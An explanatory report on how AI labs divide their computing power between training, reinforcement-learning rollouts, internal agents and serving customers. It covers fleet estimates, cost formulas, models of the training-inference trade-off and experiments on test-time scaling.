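# How AI labs divide computing power between training and inference since the arrival of reasoning models

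## What inference-time scaling is and where a lab's compute goes

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, use specialised chips in data centres for training and inference. Training creates a model, and inference runs the trained model to produce output, such as the answer to a customer's question. Until 2024 the labs improved their models mainly by putting more computing power, or compute, into training. Since then they have also relied on inference-time scaling, which means improving results by using more compute on each problem when the model runs.

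Training and inference use the same hardware. New data centres take a long time to build, so in any given month a lab has a roughly fixed number of chips to divide between them. A guest interviewed by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology policy, described an "ongoing internal competition for compute resources" at the leading companies, in which more compute for research leaves less for deployment, and wondered whether they run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. One commenter objected that chips do not move so freely, because each research team gets a budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use all of it. That is plausible over nights and weeks, but over a few quarters labs still face the trade-off, because all the budgets draw on the same limited supply of chips.

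Analysts measure these fleets in two units. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A gigawatt (GW) measures the electricity a fleet draws. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, most likely counting only the peak draw of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that to about 1.74 million H100e and estimates 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and about 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The ranges around these medians are wide, and Google DeepMind may well have had more capacity than OpenAI.

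### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the text in a very large dataset. In a simple example the philosopher Toby Ord gave in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the model is given the first four words of a passage and predicts the fifth. The training software then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the correct word slightly more likely. A pre-training run repeats this step an enormous number of times. Researchers count the work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip.

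Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable product, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that matters most for the division of compute. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt (called a rollout), and the software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. To produce a rollout, the lab runs the model much as it would for a customer, so a rollout is inference done for training. Applied Compute, a company that works on RL, describes a system in which rollout engines, built on the same kind of high-performance software that serves users, write attempts continuously. Once all the attempts at a task are complete, they enter a queue as a group, and a separate trainer draws on the queue to update the model.

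The amount of this inference is a choice. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) treat it as a budget of its own:

C = B × n × M

Here C is the total sampling compute, B the number of problems in each batch, n the number of parallel rollouts per problem and M the number of successive rounds of training. With made-up but plausible values of 128 problems per batch, 16 rollouts per problem and 1,000 rounds, the model generates about two million attempts. If each attempt is a long chain of reasoning, generating them can take a lot of compute, even though customers never see them.

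Ord compares pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time that employee spends on the job. A lab pays for training once per model, however many people use it, but pays for inference at every use.

### Three ways to spend more inference on a problem

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to generate a longer chain of reasoning. An ordinary language model writes its answer in one pass, without revising it. A reasoning model has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can split a problem into parts, notice a mistake and try another approach. Each extra token requires more computation, so a chain ten times as long needs at least ten times the compute.

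A lab can also run the model many times on the same problem and select one answer, either by majority vote or by ranking the answers with a second, learned scoring function. For computer code, it can run a set of tests that each candidate program has to pass. Much depends on this selection step, because extra attempts help little if the lab can't tell which answer is right. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model scored 74% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% with a ranking of 1,000 attempts.

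The most recent way is to use agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, where it takes a step, such as running a program or searching a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. One task can therefore involve many separate calls to the model, and an agent may re-read its own earlier work dozens or hundreds of times before it finishes, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Agents can also delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, agents sent 79% of all tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025.

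Combining these methods multiplies the compute they use. Twenty agents that each make three attempts at a problem, reasoning at length each time, use sixty times the compute of one agent making one such attempt.

### How the shift began

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly as the company added compute to either the reinforcement learning that produced the model or the model's reasoning on each problem. OpenAI called the first "train-time compute" and the second "test-time compute", which is another name for inference compute. In December 2024 the company previewed o1's successor, o3, which showed how much inference compute a model could use on a single problem. On one puzzle, which Ord says his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes, o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*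 contains.

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights, for anyone to download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, R1 came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, a figure cited in Nicolas (2026), *The moat is moot*. Google, Anthropic and xAI had all released reasoning models by the spring of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes frontier labs focusing more on reinforcement learning in the same period.

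The labs' reasons for changing course then are partly disputed. According to Ord and his interviewer, the labs had trained models larger than GPT-4 and found the gains disappointing for the money, perhaps because they were running out of high-quality text. Ord's main example is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4 and which OpenAI released with little fanfare and soon announced it would retire. He acknowledged that not everyone agrees and that the performance curve is hard to measure. The o1 results suggest a less gloomy reason that does not depend on pre-training having stalled: the labs had found a second way to use compute that reliably improved answers as they added more.

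As of December 2026, reasoning is standard in the leading models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capability index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The leading models routinely work as agents, but in November Epoch gave those two and four others real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee.

### A ledger of compute uses

Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic began releasing some figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Two months later, Dean and Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that every lab log all its workloads and publish the totals, for example every two weeks, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. The ledger below adapts their categories.

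| Use | What the chips do | Is it inference? | Usual heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Produce the model that the lab releases | No, apart from rollouts | Research |
| Experiments and data generation | Test ideas, write synthetic training text, train models that never ship | Partly | Research |
| Rollouts | Write the attempts that reinforcement learning scores | Yes | Research |
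| Internal agents | Write code, run analyses and carry out evaluations for the lab | Yes | Research |
| Serving customers | Answer paying and free users, screen traffic for misuse | Yes | Serving |
| Idle chips | Stand by as spares, sit out repairs, await first use | No | Often unstated |

Most published estimates include rollouts in the final training runs and experiments where they take place, rather than counting them separately. Most research compute goes to working out what to train, not to final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, include reinforcement learning in the cost of a final run and still find that final runs took only 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI and, among Chinese labs, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

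The rows also overlap. Dean and Larsen label part of customer service "trained on", meaning that the lab later uses those conversations as training material. A chip that handles these conversations earns revenue and generates training data at the same time.

Inference falls under several of the table's categories. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 chips and assigns 10 to final training runs, 20 to experiments, 20 to rollouts, 15 to internal agents and 30 to customers, with 5 idle. Assume for simplicity that the experiments involve no inference. Research then uses 65 chips, and inference also uses 65, because it covers the rollouts, the agents and the customers. One analyst could correctly report that the lab uses most of its compute for research, and another that it uses most of its compute for inference. This may explain some of the disagreement among real estimates. Downing (2026), in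 *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. That figure does not set an upper limit on the share of Anthropic's chips that were running inference.

The shares also depend on whether compute is counted in chip-hours, dollars or FLOP, because chips rarely reach their full speed and some jobs keep them busier than others. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning (RL) only 5% to 20%, because RL consists largely of inference. At 25% for pre-training and 10% for RL, an hour of pre-training performs two and a half times as many operations as an hour of RL on the same chip. A lab that divided its chip-hours equally between the two would use over 70% of its FLOP for pre-training.

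Estimates of a lab's compute also depend on whose chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on capacity that Epoch thinks could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably cannot use those chips for research. Epoch excludes them from its OpenAI estimate, but its Anthropic estimate includes the equivalent capacity at Amazon, Google and Microsoft because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch puts that capacity at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, so comparisons of how much each company serves are slightly inconsistent.

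### What "moving compute to inference" can mean

People who say that labs are moving compute to inference may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean that labs devote a larger share of their chips to serving customers. The relevant measure is then the split between research and serving, and OpenAI's appears to have shifted toward serving. Epoch estimates that research took the larger share of its compute in 2024 and about half in 2025. Even so, research very probably had at least twice as many chips as before, because OpenAI had some 386,000 H100e in total at the end of 2024, and half of its fleet a year later comes to about 870,000.

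They may mean that training now contains more inference, because labs run more and longer rollouts. The split between research and serving can't reveal this, since the whole change falls under research. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, is built on the difference between inference at deployment, as in o1 and R1, and inference inside a larger post-training process. It mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 using many runs of o1. According to the abstract of the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, the two have very different effects. Inference at deployment makes each use of a model more expensive and would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems. Inference during training might, at the extreme, allow a form of self-improvement. The lab would run a model at great length to get better answers than it normally gives,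 train it to produce those answers quickly, and repeat the process with the improved model.

Labs may also be using more inference internally, as their own agents take over research work. This works like serving a model to customers, except that the customer is the lab. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on its most-used internal platform, and Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's figures. These figures show that internal use is heavy, but they can't be converted into a number of chips, because an agent's compute use ranges from almost none while it waits for a test to finish to a good deal while it reasons hard.

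The three kinds of growth can reinforce one another. Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so a lab that spends more on rollouts this year commits itself to serving customers longer and more expensive answers next year. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how RL scales. On that view, the newest capabilities do cost more to serve, but the extra cost of each one need not last long.

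## Theory: the trade-off between training and inference

Some simple arithmetic gives a rough price for training a better model and for running an existing one for longer.

### What training and serving cost

A model's parameters are the same internal numbers as its weights. Many recent models use only some of them for any given token, and these are the active parameters. For each token the model reads or writes, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. The total is 6N FLOP per training token, a rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. For a model that trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens for customers:

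Training = 6 × N × D

Serving = 2 × N × T

Training and inference use equal amounts of compute when T = 3D. N cancels out, so a large model and a small one trained on the same amount of text reach this point after the same number of inference tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens requires 2.4×10^25 FLOP. Serving it requires 4×10^11 FLOP per token, so serving uses as much compute as training after 60 trillion tokens. At one trillion tokens a day, that takes 60 days. If the lab then trains the model to reason and its answers become ten times longer, the same questions require ten trillion tokens a day, and serving reaches the same total in 6 days.

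Ege Erdil made a similar check on OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Language models were then trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and such a model has used as much compute for inference as for training once it has generated 30 trillion. OpenAI therefore probably used about as much compute each year for inference as for training. Erdil thought this an odd coincidence and explained it by arguing that labs can substitute one kind of compute for the other.

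### What the formula leaves out

The 2N rule ignores attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back over earlier text as it processes each new token. This was reasonable in 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, left attention out because it typically took less than 10% of the compute. But attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it increases the 2N by a fraction of roughly L/(12 × W), where L is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For a model of width 10,000, attention adds less than 1% at 1,024 tokens, the length they mostly used, but doubles the arithmetic at 120,000 tokens.

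Reading from memory makes long answers even more demanding. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and has to read them back each time it writes a new one. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) converted this reading into an equivalent amount of arithmetic and estimated that, once an answer passes 4,096 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much as the parameter arithmetic counted under the 2N rule. The computation for attention grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long can need up to a hundred times as much. The 6 days in the example are therefore probably too many. Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend sparse attention, which removes much of this extra computation by having the model look back at only part of the text.

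The formula also counts operations, whereas a lab pays for chip-hours. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single customer. Providers therefore process many requests together, so that one reading serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the batch size at which reading and arithmetic take equal time:

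batch size = (bytes per parameter × operations per second) / (2 × bytes read per second)

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this comes to about 300 requests. A chip that handles one request at a time would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Batches are hard to fill when customers want fast answers, because speed requires spreading each batch over more chips. When Erdil accounted for how much customers value speed, the efficient setups for five well-known models used batches of about 60 to 250 requests, spread over 7 to 100 chips.

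*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) cites utilisation as low as 1% for generating text, against 40% to 60% for training. Large labs with many customers should do much better than 1%. But if generation achieves a quarter of the utilisation of training, serving the model in the example takes 15 days, instead of 60, to use as many chip-hours as training did.

### How one kind of compute replaces the other

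The simplest way to reduce inference compute by using more training compute is to train a smaller model for longer. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that, for a given amount of training compute, model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Practitioners turned this into a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule gives the best model for the training budget but leaves out the compute needed to run it. A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same quality and needs less compute for each token it generates. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

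Sardana and colleagues calculated which model reaches a given quality with the least total compute, 6ND + 2NT. If a lab expects little use, the Chinchilla recipe is close to the best. But a lab that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens during inference should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. Training then takes 29% more FLOP and inference 55% less, which cuts the total by 28%. These percentages imply that inference would take about two thirds of the total under the Chinchilla recipe and about 43% with the smaller model.

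The real saving may be smaller than Sardana and colleagues calculated. They trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that quality kept improving even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, the most they tried. But it improved more slowly than one would predict from runs of ordinary length, and their calculation uses the original Chinchilla estimates. A lab also has to choose the model's size before it knows how many people will use it.

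Search can also substitute for training. The cleanest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, for which Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. Such a program searches ahead through possible moves, using a neural network to judge each position it considers. Jones could vary the training and the search separately. A program with 10 times more training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position.

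Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, collected evidence on five techniques. As a rule of thumb, they found that each can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 while increasing the other by somewhat more than that. Generating many attempts can replace much more training compute when a computer can easily check the answers, as it can for code. They estimated that a million times more inference could then replace a thousand times more training. They had low confidence in this figure because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data and results on an easier mathematics benchmark levelled off.

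The classic estimates of the exchange rate between training and inference compute omit chain of thought, the technique behind reasoning models, because researchers found too little data on how its benefits grow with compute. Chain of thought is now the most important case, and experiments since o1 have begun to fill the gap.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether heavy inference favours small models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts. With a fixed amount of inference per question, a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 10% of the time finds the answer within ten attempts 65% of the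 time. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and concluded that labs planning to use many attempts should train much smaller models for much longer than the Chinchilla recipe suggests.

Sadhukhan and colleagues found that small models are less efficient than their size suggests, because the memory needed for an answer shrinks far less than the model does. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters occupies 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 gigabytes to keep track of 32,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version needs only 8 gigabytes for the same number of tokens. They also found that, up to about 14 billion parameters, it was better to use extra compute on a larger model than on longer reasoning or more attempts.

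Much of the disagreement comes from the length of the answers tested. Roberts and colleagues tested models with fewer than a billion parameters on simple questions with short answers, where the 2N rule works well. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which in practice requires a reliable way to pick out the right one. Sadhukhan and colleagues' work seems the better guide for reasoning models because they tested long reasoning on competition mathematics and programming, which is closer to how labs now use their models.

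### The best split under a fixed budget

If a lab can substitute training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, it should do so until neither substitution reduces the total. Epoch AI's essay gives a simple case in which a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute. A lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 and 10. Customers would notice no difference, and the total would fall from 101 units to 20.

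The general result takes a few lines. Suppose performance depends on the logarithm of each kind of compute, so that every doubling brings the same gain:

performance = a × log(training) + b × log(inference)

One more unit of training adds a/training to performance, and one more unit of inference adds b/inference. With a fixed total, the lab does best when these are equal, which gives:

training / inference = a / b

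By Jones's figure, 10 times more training makes up for 15 times less inference, so a × log(10) = b × log(15), and a/b is about 1.18. Training should therefore get about 54% of the compute and inference about 46%.

The same rule gives a range of results for the exchange rates of Villalobos and Atkinson. Those rates are averages over the whole span of each trade-off, and the rate at any one point can differ.

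| Trade-off | Less inference | More training | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex, Jones | 15 times | 10 times | 54% |
| Search in Hex, weak play, Villalobos and Atkinson | 40 times | 10 times | 62% |
| Search in Hex, strong play, Villalobos and Atkinson | 13 times | 40 times | 41% |
| Smaller model, longer training, Villalobos and Atkinson | 5 times | 16 times | 37% |
| Many coding attempts, costly checking, Villalobos and Atkinson | 28 times | 10 times | 59% |
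| Many coding attempts, cheap checking, Villalobos and Atkinson | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 67% |

The exchange rates vary enormously, but the shares all fall between about a third and two thirds. Giving one use ten times as much compute as the other would be justified only if a 10-fold increase in one could replace a 10-billion-fold increase in the other, and no exchange rate in the table is close to that.

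The logarithms also make the result less sensitive to some of the omissions above. If generating text uses chips inefficiently, the lab gets fewer operations from each chip-hour of inference, but the best division of chip-hours stays the same. If the number of questions doubles and the fleet doesn't grow, the lab should keep the same split and give each question half as much compute.

Moderate departures from the best split also make little difference. When a and b are equal, the best split is 50:50, but a lab that chooses 70:30 needs only about 9% more compute to get the same result. At 90:10 it needs 67% more. So the argument can rule out extreme splits, but it gives little basis for choosing between devoting 40% and 65% of a lab's chips to research, and that choice can easily depend on other considerations.

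### Where the assumptions fail

Training can replace only so much inference, because a search must consider at least one position and a model must generate at least the tokens in its answer. If a lab has already used every known way to reduce the compute its model needs to run and demand is still enormous, inference will use most of its compute, because more training can no longer reduce it. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for its conclusion to be wrong. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to reduce compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, except on tasks where answers are easy to check.

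The exchange rate also depends on the task and on how good the model already is. More time to think helps a model split a problem into steps but does little to supply a fact it never learned. In Hex, as the table shows, weak players should put most of their compute into training, while strong players need more search. At perfect play the trade-off disappears, because only one combination of training and search reaches it with the least compute. A lab's overall split between training and inference is therefore an average over very different tasks.

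The argument also treats training as one run that produces one model, whereas Denain and Wu estimate that final runs use only about a tenth to a quarter of research compute. The effect on the split depends on whether experiments grow in proportion to final training. Suppose every unit of final training requires nine units of experiments. Training then takes ten times as much compute, but the same logarithms still give research 54% of the total, with about 5% of the total going to final runs. If the experiments instead take a fixed, one-time amount of compute, the lab should set that amount aside and split only the remainder 54 to 46 between final training and inference, so research's total share is higher.

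Neither version fully describes research. An experiment may reveal a method that reduces the computing power needed to train and run every later model, and competitors may copy it. The Hex programs don't help estimate the value of such discoveries.

### Serving now or researching for later

So far the lab's only aim has been the quality of its answers, but a company also has to pay for its chips. A chip-hour used to serve customers earns revenue now, while one used for research contributes to a better model later.

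Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the trade-off to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, using made-up round numbers. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute and devotes half of it to research. The other half serves customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Raising the research share to 70% would allow a model only 1.4 times as large, and with logarithmic returns the extra $20 billion would probably be better spent elsewhere. The company still has to do both, because without serving customers it would have no revenue to buy next year's chips, and without training its model would soon be outdated.

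Companies order chips a year or two before they know how many customers they will have. If demand is lower than expected, the spare chips go to research, and the company gets stronger models but loses money. If demand is higher, research gets fewer chips and profits rise. Amodei said the split "doesn't get determined by you." This is probably too strong, since a company can raise prices, limit use or turn customers away. But uncertain demand explains why the research share may change from year to year without any change of strategy. It also explains Anthropic's caution about buying compute, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the spending of the largest technology companies. Amodei argued that a company could go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for tenfold growth and the growth came a year late.

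A small model shows how the choice responds to events. Let m be the revenue that one megawatt of chips earns in a year of serving. Let c be the value to the lab of a dollar of revenue today, which exceeds 1 when cash is short. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more megawatt of research is v/R, where R is the number of megawatts already doing research and v reflects how much a better model would be worth. If there are enough customers to fill the remaining chips, the lab should expand research until the two uses are worth the same:

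R = v / (c × m)

If a lab has 1,000 megawatts, m is $50 million, v is $25 billion and c is 1, it should use 500 megawatts for research. The formula leaves out the cost of the chips because the lab has already committed to paying for them. The $50 million is realistic for a leading lab. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gave it as the highest figure Anthropic had reached, against a compute cost of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt.

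If a rival releases a better model and m falls to $40 million because customers leave or demand lower prices, research should grow to 625 megawatts, since each chip taken away from customers now costs the lab less. If catching up would win the customers back, v rises too and the shift is larger. If the lab no longer expects to catch up, v falls and the shift may reverse. Either way, the lab has less revenue for next year's chips, so research can get a larger share of its computing power but fewer megawatts. Amodei expects competition to raise research budgets, but not enough to eliminate all profit, because there are only a few firms and their models differ.

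A chip shortage has a different effect. If customers bid up the price of capacity and m rises to $62.5 million, research should shrink to 400 megawatts. If the lab keeps its prices steady, research stays at 500 megawatts and customers face tighter limits.

A shortage is harder on labs with weaker models. Such a lab can always rent its chips to someone else, so m can't fall below the rental price. Dylan Patel thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to secure 70% of the world's compute in 2028. A lab that earns less than that from its own customers would then give up two to five times as much rent for each megawatt it used for research as it would at current prices. It might well decide to rent out its chips instead, as SpaceX has begun to do.

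Outside funding affects research by changing c. Suppose a lab can't borrow or sell shares on good terms, and a dollar of revenue is worth $1.25 to it because the money pays for chips it could not otherwise afford. With c at 1.25, research in the original example falls from 500 megawatts to 400. Investors who will cover losses while the lab develops its next model bring c back towards 1, and research rises again. But investors often judge a lab by its revenue, and then each dollar of sales also helps it raise more capital, which pushes c up and reduces research.

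Over a longer period, training and inference support each other. According to Dylan Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic paid for their growth mainly with investors' money until early 2026 and have since relied increasingly on revenue. A lab that earns $50 from $10 of serving capacity can spend the remaining $40 on training. More serving this year leaves fewer chips for research, but the revenue can pay for more research next year if the lab can find chips to buy and its current model stays good enough to sell.

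## Experiments: what extra inference compute buys

The calculations above assume that every doubling of inference compute produces about the same gain. Since 2024, researchers have tested this assumption on language models, mostly with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Matching the method to the problem

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 test questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. They ran the model 2,048 times on each question and sorted the questions into five difficulty groups by how often it was right. They then compared several ways to use the same amount of inference compute.

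The simplest method was to generate up to 256 independent answers and pick one with a verifier, a second model trained to score each step of a solution. Beam search used the verifier earlier, to discard weak partial solutions and extend only the promising ones. The researchers also trained a version of the model to revise its own answer repeatedly.

Easy questions gained most from revisions, probably because the first answer was usually close to right. Harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Beam search helped on moderately hard questions, but on easy ones it did worse as the budget grew, because it found more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method helped much. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty matched the results of plain repeated attempts while using as little as a quarter of the compute,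 for instance 64 attempts instead of 256. That saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, which in this experiment took 2,048 attempts per question.

Snell and colleagues also compared the model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The larger model needs more compute for training and for every token, so for the same total the small one can use more inference on each question. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of inference tokens divided by the number of training tokens, the small model can multiply its inference by:

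M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

With M at 14, this comes to 258 times when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. Heavier use spreads the larger model's extra training compute over more answers, so each answer's share is smaller. Snell and colleagues found that extra inference generally worked better on easy and medium questions when R was low. On hard questions, or with heavy use, the larger model usually did better.

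The model in the earlier example, trained on 20 trillion tokens and processing one trillion a day, passes an R of 0.79 after 16 days and reaches 22 in a little over 14 months. So the best-known version of the result, that a small model can beat one 14 times its size, applies least to the models with the most customers. *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster on AI regulation by Caparelli Piochi, repeats the claim without these conditions. The larger model in the comparison also got no extra inference compute or training data, so the result doesn't show how well a lab could do by increasing model size, training data and inference compute together.

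Later experiments give stronger evidence that extra inference compute helps than that any particular method is best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on MATH questions with the right search strategy, but that the right strategy depends heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the question. For *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. No strategy was best in every case, but for a given type of model, results from the best available strategy kept improving as they added compute.

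### Many attempts, and finding the right one

A model can solve more problems if it makes many attempts at each. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured "coverage", the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6%, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

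In that experiment, the benchmark's own tests identified the successful fixes. Results are much worse without such a check. On MATH, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer per question, by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the same increase in attempts improved accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

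Roberts and colleagues compared small and large models while holding both training and inference compute fixed, which few experiments do. In one comparison, a model with 37 million parameters could make about 24 attempts at a question with the compute that a 901-million-parameter model would use for one. The smaller model, which was trained for much longer, solved 57.9% of a set of simple reasoning questions at least once, compared with 18.4% for the larger one. On a test of school science, both stayed below 0.2%. These percentages measure coverage, not how often a model would choose the correct final answer.

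Reinforcement learning (RL) can reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model was right more often on its first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. Before training, a hypothetical model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. It averages 15.5% on a single attempt and almost certainly solves both problems within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it makes.

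Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence of this narrowing. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But coverage didn't always shrink. On a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. The gains from RL and repeated sampling therefore overlap by an amount that varies by task, so a lab that measures them separately can't simply add them up.

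### Why each gain costs more than the last

OpenAI published two charts with o1 that plot accuracy on a mathematics competition against compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference. The points lie close to straight lines, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the inference chart as showing that a hundredfold increase in compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%.

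Suppose that an answer with 20% accuracy costs one cent. On a straight line through those two points, 50% accuracy costs ten cents and 80% costs a dollar:

| Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost of a million questions | Extra cost of the last 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.01 | $10,000 | |
| 50% | $0.10 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 80% | $1.00 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

Both steps add 30 percentage points, but the second takes ten times as much compute as the first. Anywhere on the line, adding 10 points multiplies the compute required by about 2.15.

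For repeated attempts, the spread of difficulty among problems can explain this shape. If a test contains three equal groups of problems, one that a model solves about once in 10 attempts, one about once in 100 and one about once in 1,000, each tenfold increase in attempts makes the model likely to solve problems from one more group. The line bends when no groups are left, and a percentage score has to flatten before it reaches 100. Brown and colleagues found roughly straight lines over several orders of magnitude for most of their models and tasks, with formal mathematical proofs as the clearest exception.

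Training also takes steeply more compute as models improve. Ord told 80,000 Hours that each halving of a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. Labs paid for that compute because a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that is right 80% of the time at each step finishes 11% of tasks, and one that is right 90% of the time finishes 35%.

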